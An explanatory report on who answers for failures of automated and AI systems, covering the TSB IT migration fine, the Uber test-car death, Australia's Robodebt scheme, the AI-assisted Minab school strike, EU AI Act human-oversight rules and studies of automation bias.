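TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell took over TSB in 2015 and expected to save money by moving it to a version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, was to build and run the new platform. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, but TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work.

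Abarca had run SABIS in Spain before he joined TSB in October 2015, so at TSB he was supervising his old company. He may have been inclined to trust it, though the PRA made no finding about that.

His statement of responsibilities covered TSB's information technology and the design and management of the migration. He shared the bank's outsourcing duties with another senior manager, but he was the one responsible for SABIS. TSB's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank and harm its customers.

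TSB had warnings before the main migration. It moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and every one of these moves ran into problems. In October 2017 a group of executives that included Abarca reported that testing had missed some defects and that recovery from some incidents had been too slow. That month the board also heard that TSB still did not understand the risks in SABIS's services and supply chain. Abarca had by then been instrumental in postponing the main migration, which TSB had planned for November, and the PRA accepts that he never intended to go ahead before the bank was ready.

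### The assurances he relied on

The final decision came after two weeks of letters and confirmations in April 2018.

1. On 4 April, SABIS asked its most critical subcontractors to confirm that they were ready. Three of the four had replied by the next day.
2. On 5 April, SABIS wrote to Abarca. A few tests remained, but the writer said "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern".
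3. On 10 April, the fourth subcontractor's confirmation arrived. TSB's board met the same day to decide whether to commit to the migration and give up its fallback, a separate copy of the Lloyds system.
4. On 17 April, SABIS finished the outstanding tests. Abarca attested that SABIS was ready, and wrote of its assurance, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."
5. On 18 April, the board considered a memorandum of 972 pages recommending that TSB go ahead. SABIS's letter was not among the board's papers.

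All but one of the subcontractors' confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests. These caveats did not reach the board. SABIS told Abarca that it had "positive written confirmation" from three suppliers, and Abarca gave the board one paragraph about SABIS. An American chief executive who collects sub-certificates before signing the accounts risks missing caveats in the same way.

TSB moved its data off the Lloyds system over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile, telephone and branch services failed, and by then returning to the Lloyds system was practically impossible. The failures affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve them fully. The bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

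### What he should have checked

The PRA faulted Abarca for not finding out whether SABIS had looked critically at its subcontractors' answers, and for not asking SABIS for an updated confirmation before the board decided. It also said he should have made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the early services went wrong. The PRA did not expect him to test the platform himself, but it did expect more than contracts that complied with the outsourcing rules. It wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", a principle close to the non-delegable duty that Jack Gillum lost his engineering licence for breaching.

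The PRA found no dishonesty or recklessness. It set the fine at 15% of Abarca's annual income of about £777,000, then reduced it by 30% because he settled early. That left £81,620, or about five and a half weeks' pay. The two regulators had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

External consultants wrote more than 40 reports on the migration, and the bank's risk and audit teams both gave the board their opinions on it. Without a statement of responsibilities, Abarca could have blamed any of them.

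Faults in configuration, capacity and coding directly caused the failure, and a more sceptical reader of SABIS's letter might not have discovered them. The PRA concluded that Abarca's failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but the rule he broke required him to take reasonable steps, so the PRA could fine him without showing that he would have prevented the disruption by acting differently.

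### Whether the regime works

It is hard to tell whether naming managers has made banks behave better. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) describes the regime as "widely regarded" as having improved the safety and soundness of firms. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) reports broad agreement that it is effective. But these are opinions, and many come from firms that were replying to their own regulator. Banks also faced other new rules after the crisis, so an improvement since 2016 could have several causes. Researchers could compare banks with firms that came under the regime later, but an insurer or a fund manager differs from a bank in too many other ways for the comparison to provide strong evidence.

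Completed cases against individuals are scarce, and O'Connor calls the action against Abarca "relatively rare". The regulators had fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Staley was fined for his own conduct, whereas Abarca failed in supervising others, and it is much harder to hold an individual responsible for that kind of failure without a written list of duties.

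A low number of cases might mean that managers are careful because they know they could be penalised, or equally that they worry little because they have noticed how rarely anyone is. Abarca was fined five years after the migration, and five weeks' pay is not a severe penalty, although a public finding may damage a career more than the fine does.

HM Treasury received 58 responses to a consultation in 2025, many of them from banks, insurers and trade associations. Firms with many certified staff said that yearly certification required thousands of individual assessments, and several respondents thought the certificate had become a formality. Others objected to updating a statement of responsibilities whenever someone temporarily covered for a colleague. A minority defended certification, saying that it keeps people below the top level accountable.

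Several firms also said that personal accountability deterred candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. This is a drawback, but it is also some evidence that managers take the regime seriously, since people don't usually turn down a senior job because of a formality.

Defensive paperwork is hard to separate from useful paperwork. A manager who records every question she puts to a supplier may be protecting herself, but such a record would also have given the PRA most of what it wanted to know about Abarca. A certificate that repeats someone's annual appraisal is much easier to do without.

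### The reforms of 2026

The government and the regulators aim to halve the burden of the regime while keeping individual accountability. They have started with changes that did not need a new law, most of which took effect on 24 April 2026.

When a senior manager left unexpectedly, a firm used to have 12 weeks to get a replacement approved. It now has 12 weeks to apply, and a stand-in can carry on until the regulator decides. Stand-ins must follow the senior managers' conduct rules. Firms can also issue certificates by email, and since July they no longer have to certify the same person several times for overlapping roles.

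Firms now have up to six months to send the regulators an updated statement of responsibilities, and if responsibilities have changed several times, they need only send the latest version. This rule change is small, but it matters most for tracing responsibility because the regulators' copy can be out of date when something goes wrong. Firms must still keep the full history, so an investigator should be able to recover it if the firm has kept it properly.

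Larger changes need an Act of Parliament. The government wants to remove certification from the statute and let the regulators decide which senior appointments firms need only notify them of. It would also repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities and let the regulators write their own rules. In April it promised to introduce the legislation "as soon as parliamentary time allows", after which the regulators would consult again.

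Certification could probably be removed without much loss if firms keep checking that their staff are competent. Changing the statements needs more care. Some respondents told HM Treasury that the statutory requirements stop firms from diluting responsibilities, and Abarca's case supports them. If TSB had described his duties vaguely, he could have argued that someone else was responsible for SABIS.

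### Why no manager is responsible for AI alone

The regulators have not created a senior management function for AI. They raised the possibility in a 2022 discussion paper, and most respondents opposed it. Banks use AI in many departments, and whoever runs a department already answers for what happens there.

For most uses that seems right. Suppose a bank has one model that decides on loans and another that looks for fraud, and a head of AI answers for both. The head of lending could then treat wrongful refusals as a technical matter. The head of AI does not set lending policy, so might be unable to do much about them and, under Davies's "fundamental law", could not fairly answer for them. Leaving responsibility with each department works less well when several departments share a model. If its supplier changes it overnight, each department may assume that another has checked the new version.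 A bank can deal with this by naming one person to answer for the supplier, as TSB did with SABIS.

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what would happen. They asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on who should be accountable when AI harms customers.

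The FCA's board had meanwhile asked Mills, one of its executive directors, to look further ahead. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and found that no firm wanted to change the accountability model, although many were considering how to comply as they automated more. It describes five roles that a person can have alongside AI, which might apply to a loan application as follows.

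| Human role | What happens to the application |
|---|---|
| Operator | An employee uses AI as a tool, for example to summarise it |
| Collaborator | The employee and the AI work through it together |
| Consultant | The AI compares the options and recommends one, and the employee decides |
| Approver | The AI prepares the decision, and the employee authorises it |
| Observer | The AI decides within agreed limits, and the employee monitors the results |

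According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the review considers the regime robust for the first three roles. The approver is a harder case because someone who authorises hundreds of prepared decisions a day may stop reading them, and the record will still show a human approval for each.

Mills recommends that the FCA monitor how far firms move down this list and clarify what it expects of their managers. Firms would have to show good results through continuous monitoring, not just a check before launch. When the review came out in July, A&O Shearman expected a publication on good and poor practice later in the year (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026).

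### Reasonable steps for a model nobody can explain

Abarca's case suggests that a manager does not have to be able to explain a model. The PRA fined him for accepting an assurance without finding out enough about its basis, not for failing to understand the platform's code.

Even if a head of lending can't say why an outside company's model refused a particular loan applicant, she can have staff test the model on past applications before launch, cap the size of the loans it may grant, and have people re-examine a sample of its refusals every month. She can also decide in advance what result would make her switch it off, and keep another way of processing applications in case she has to.

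A regulator can examine whether these steps are adequate. Suppose that 2% of the model's refusals are mistakes, and that an update doubles the figure to 4%. In a monthly sample of 100 refusals, her staff would expect to find about four mistakes after the update. But they would find four or more in about one month out of seven even if nothing had changed, so she could easily dismiss the result as bad luck. In a sample of 1,000, they would expect 40 mistakes instead of 20, and a rise that large would almost never happen by chance. A regulator could criticise her for checking only 100 refusals, and nobody would have to explain how the model works.

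Monitoring works best for mistakes that are frequent and reversible. TSB migrated once and could not undo it, so it had to do its checks beforehand. A refused applicant also cannot learn from error rates what was wrong with the application. If the bank owes its customers a reason and cannot get a reliable one from the model, a reasonable manager may have to use a simpler model.

Speed creates another difficulty, because the PRA considers how much time a manager had to act. An AI agent could make thousands of payments before anybody looked at one. Its manager could truthfully say she had no time to step in, but she had allowed it to work at that speed. It would be fairer to judge her on what she did beforehand, such as limiting the total it could pay out or setting an automatic stop.

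She may also struggle to get information from the supplier. TSB could not see all the risks even though it and SABIS belonged to the same group. Mills reports that financial firms depend on a core group of US-based models, and a single British bank may have little influence over the companies that make them. Some of those companies have legal duties, but the PRA's reasoning implies that a bank's manager cannot rely on those duties. If the supplier answers her questions with a letter saying that it feels comfortable, she should restrict what the model may do, or not use it.

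Under the proposal that the government dropped in 2015, a manager would have had to prove her own case. If nobody could establish why a model failed, or what would have prevented the failure, she would have borne the risk of that uncertainty and might have avoided opaque models altogether. The regulator now bears that risk, and a manager could even benefit from using a model that nobody can examine. Requiring her to keep records of the tests, limits and alarms she put in place would remove much of that advantage, because the regulator could point to any that were missing.

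## Three failures of automated systems and who was blamed

A bank manager who answers for an AI model has time to test it and limit what it may do, but a person who watches a machine while it runs may have only seconds to correct it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of those accidents, and coined the term *moral crumple zone* for the way such people can be blamed afterwards.

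A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but here an operator with little control absorbs the blame. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that this can happen by accident or on purpose, and that it protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Agreeing that the operator was careless lets people avoid examining the design closely.

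Some operators who were blamed had plenty of control and misused it, so blame alone doesn't show that an operator had little control. The questions to ask in each case below are therefore who made the decisions that led to the harm, who could have stopped it, and who was blamed.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was in the driver's seat.

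The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from data and video that the car recorded. This timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
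| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
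| 1.2 | She is a bicycle again, directly in the car's path. It is too late to steer around her, and the software begins a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous locations, so after each change it had to predict her path without them.

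### Why the car did not brake

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car gave the operator no signal that the delay had begun. When the delay ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.

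A rough calculation shows how much this rule mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, at which the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop. It would have needed more in practice, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Under Uber's rule the collision therefore counted as unavoidable, and the software did not brake hard. Yet the police found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

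The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's commands should take priority. These changes suggest that Uber could have kept Volvo's emergency braking active before the crash.

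Uber had removed a human safeguard too. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then simplified the recording with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a useful backup.

### The case against the operator

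Vasquez was not watching the road. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, according to the streaming company's records. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and had given her three weeks of training. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving.

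The operator could probably have prevented Herzberg's death. The road had street lights, and nothing blocked the operator's view when the radar first detected Herzberg, 350 feet ahead. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or at least reduce its force.

Her explanations also conflict. She told investigators she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Billeaud's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). If that is true, her distraction is more forgivable, but she still wasn't watching the road, which was her main job.

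Uber, however, had good reason to expect this kind of lapse. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, and the investigators considered Vasquez's long glances a typical result. Uber filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings. In the year before the crash, its checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and Uber fired nine of them. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings.

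Uber also knew about jaywalkers, though its software did not account for them. Its training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators said they routinely met real ones. Thompson holds leaders responsible for failures they should have known were probable, and by that standard Uber's managers bore considerable responsibility.

### One guilty plea

Nobody prosecuted Uber. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with the company on a public safety campaign, so it referred the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash*, 2019). In March 2019 the Yavapai prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (letter quoted in KQED, 2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing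 programme (Fortune, 2019).

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor, according to Billeaud, replied that she had "one job and one job only".

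Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had a brake pedal and about five seconds to use it, so she had real control, and it was fair to hold her responsible for not looking. But she had no say over the braking delay, the disconnected Volvo brakes or the missing colleague. If Uber had decided any of these differently, Herzberg might have survived despite Vasquez's inattention.

Uber was much less clear about who had to make the tests safe than about who had to watch the road. It had no dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations covered those duties. A British bank regulator would have asked what steps that person had taken to deal with distracted operators. The NTSB's findings on Uber's safety culture would have been useful early evidence in such a case, but the NTSB doesn't assign blame, and prosecutors could only pursue crimes.

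### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt was an automated scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) launched in 2015 to find welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported. It had no equivalent of Vasquez. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the scheme's method.

1. Take a person's income for the whole year from tax office data.
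2. Divide it by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
3. Compare the average with what the person reported earning in each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person for evidence that they did not under-report.
5. If they can't provide it, demand repayment of the benefits they supposedly should not have received.

Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. The benefit, using simplified rates, is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so the system treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.

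| While Mia is on benefits | In reality | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit she received | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people often claim benefits because their work is irregular, and many recipients' earnings varied a lot.

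The scheme checked for debts as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so Mia might have had to find payslips from an employer she left five years earlier. Australia began requiring people on benefits to prove their innocence at about the time Britain stopped requiring this of senior bankers. The bankers were much more likely to have kept the records they would need.

DHS wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each on average (The New Daily, 2023). One of them was Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne who had just finished maternity leave. In 2017 the welfare agency took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, though she had agreed to a payment plan, and she could not afford medical care for her daughter. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) tells her story and notes that people have linked the scheme to suicides.

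The system did not learn or behave unpredictably. Anyone who knew how it worked could have found the flaw with a calculator, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes.

### The advice that changed nothing

In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers told the Department of Social Services (DSS), a separate department from DHS, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt in 2022 and 2023 found no evidence that this advice reached DHS at the time.

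But some people at DHS did learn that DSS had advised that averaging was unlawful. The Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, knew this by March 2015. He was central to drafting the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee that month. The proposal did not mention averaging or the legal problem with it, and it was one of 51 budget proposals on social services, so the ministers had little chance of discovering either themselves.

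By the end of 2016, the public was complaining about inaccurate debts and critics were questioning whether averaging was legal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry. According to the Royal Commission, officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice but falsely claimed that DHS had since changed the scheme to deal with the problem. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt was operating within the law.

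DHS had paused the scheme that January and now resumed it. In September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging broke social security law. Shortly afterwards, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. It also cancelled the existing ones and promised refunds.

The Ombudsman was independent of DHS and DSS but relied on their officials for the facts, much as TSB's board relied on one paragraph about its supplier. A check like this can make things worse if someone misleads the checker. In this case, officials could then cite the Ombudsman's conclusion when anyone else complained.

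### What happened to the officials

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Five were senior public servants, and the sixth was Scott Morrison, who had been Minister for Social Services in 2015 and later became prime minister.

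The National Anti-Corruption Commission began investigating in April 2025 and reported in March 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Catherine Halbert, whom the Royal Commission had also accused of misleading the Ombudsman.

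The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It had made its findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and key admissions made during the investigation would have been inadmissible. Keeping such admissions out of criminal court may encourage people to speak more openly, as in air accident investigations, but it may also make them harder to punish.

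Both officials have retired, according to The Point (2026). Morrison, as minister, had authorised DHS to develop the plan. Canberra Daily reports that the investigators blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026), he welcomed the result and said it supported his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice.

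The government released the sealed chapter that month, after all the investigations that followed from the Royal Commission had finished. Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek explain in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report* that the Royal Commissioner had wanted it withheld to avoid prejudicing any future trial.

Taxpayers are still paying compensation for robodebt. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for victims, on top of refunds and about A$112 million that they received in 2022. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers running the settlement expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. Victims who chose an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

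Both findings of corruption concern what officials told other officials. The investigators had to decide whether six people had acted corruptly at particular moments, not who should answer for taking money from people who didn't owe it. That left a large gap, because an official could have helped run the scheme for years without lying to anybody and had nothing to fear from the investigation. For most of that time the recipients bore the cost, though they had no control over the system. Davies's term "accountability sink" describes this better than "moral crumple zone", because recipients could complain but for years could not get the method changed.

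### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime.

President Trump publicly blamed Iran for the school strike. But in March the Pentagon opened an investigation, whose investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Their involvement leaves little doubt that the missiles were American.

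The campaign used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

Maven's role in this strike is much less certain. Most of the public evidence comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the officials also described flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, and its headline names only AI, although its summary of the evidence lists AI as one of several causes.

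These causes could easily have combined. An old image can mislead a human analyst as well as a computer, so the school might have been hit even without AI. But a slower process gives people more chances to notice that an image is old. Erfan writes that Maven was doing work that used to take human analysts hours, and that the cuts had gutted an office responsible for protecting civilians. If both are true, the military lost some of those chances just as it was choosing targets faster.

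The companies have said little to settle the matter. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true even if Maven recommended the school, because software can work as designed and still pass on an outdated record.

Maven was reportedly using Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

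They may well be right, but a person can make the final decision and still rely too much on AI. If one team had worked around the clock to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours, it would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten teams would have had about 14 minutes. The military may have prepared many of the targets long before the war, which would have left more time to review them but also more time for the images to go out of date.

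Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still had not published them by 26 November, according to Newsweek, so outsiders cannot tell who approved the target, what that person saw on the screen, or how long they had to decide.

### What US policy asks of commanders

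The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it revised in 2023. The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every target, though people often assume it does. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the laws of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

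Under the directive, an *autonomous* weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but semi-autonomous weapons don't need these approvals.

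If an officer approved the school as a target and then sent missiles to its coordinates, the strike would not count as autonomous under these definitions, even if software had suggested the target. In that case, it would not have needed the extra approval. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's rules are strictest for weapons that choose their own targets, but a person who accepts nearly every recommendation may add little protection.

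Under the laws of war, the officer and the commander would still have had to do what was feasible to verify that a target was military, and to hold back if they expected the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. An honest and reasonable mistake is not usually a war crime. This also limits command responsibility, because a superior answers for subordinates' crimes but not for all of their errors.

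The directive does not specify how much judgment is "appropriate". An officer who spends an hour comparing a recommendation with new satellite images exercises judgment, but so does one who looks at a screen for a minute and presses a key, though in a weaker sense. A better test might be based on what the commander did beforehand, as in the rules for British bank managers. It would cover whether anyone checked the age of the images behind Maven's recommendations, how many targets each officer had to approve in an hour, and whether an officer could hold one back without having to justify the delay. If the Pentagon punishes someone who had only a minute and an undated image, Elish's term will fit that person much better than it fits Vasquez.

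## Who must answer for AI systems under law and company policy

An officer who approves targets at one a minute is formally a human check on an AI system. The European Union's AI Act tries to make such checks effective by listing what the human must be able to do. American state laws mostly put duties on the companies that build *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose systems. Almost none of these rules identifies an individual who must answer for a model's release, and the company that built the model still decides whether to release it.

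| Instrument | Who has the duty | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The company that makes the system and the organisation that uses it, which picks human overseers | An overseer can stop it in use |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The company, which allocates roles internally | The company before release, the European Commission afterwards |
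| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The company | The company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company, with an outside auditor from 2028 | The company |
| White House Accord | The company, with a safety team, an auditor and a board committee | The company |

### The human overseer in the EU

The AI Act is strict about *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. It calls the company that develops a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*.

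The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to build the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it safely and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

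If these rules had covered Uber's test car, an investigator applying Article 14 would have asked why Uber's software gave Rafaela Vasquez no signal while it delayed braking, as well as why she was not watching the road.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because a second reviewer who usually defers to the first catches few errors. Suppose one reviewer wrongly confirms a false match 20% of the time. Two independent reviewers would both do so 4% of the time. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and goes along with it 90% of the time, the false match gets through 18% of the time.

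Police, border and asylum authorities need not have two people verify a match where EU or national law treats that requirement as disproportionate. This exempts some of the cases where a false match does the most harm, because it can lead to an arrest.

None of this applies yet, because in summer 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start that August. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The same amendments weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies must now "support the development" of their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

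### Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Experiments suggest that competence and training are not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
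| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Some of those errors might have happened without the AI.

Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who got sound advice throughout scored 84.9%, while those who got advice with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by about 23 percentage points.

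Hiring is one of the Act's high-risk uses. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations strongly favoured one racial group, people followed them up to 90% of the time.

A reviewer can also make a good system worse. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer as alert as the very experienced radiologists would correct about 46 of these errors. But if the reviewer also wrongly overrules 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, the review adds 198 new errors. It is then worthwhile only if the errors it removes are much more serious than those it adds.

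In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them tended to help where people outperformed the AI and to hurt where the AI outperformed people. Most of the AI systems in these studies are now old, and people outperform AI at fewer tasks each year. Human reviewers are likely to remain most useful where they have information the system lacks, such as a patient's history.

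A regulator that wants to know whether oversight works has to measure it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well overseers perform. A checklist would confirm that a hospital had trained its radiologists and given them a way to overrule the software. The regulator would learn more by slipping known errors into the radiologists' work and counting how many they caught.

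### The EU code for general-purpose models

Article 14 concerns people who watch a system in use. The EU also has a voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which covers the models underneath many such systems. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models that could pose *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harm to the public.

Companies that sign commit to defining who is responsible for these risks at every level of the organisation. They must assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that it is being done. They also commit to giving those responsible enough resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a section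 on each of these three commitments.

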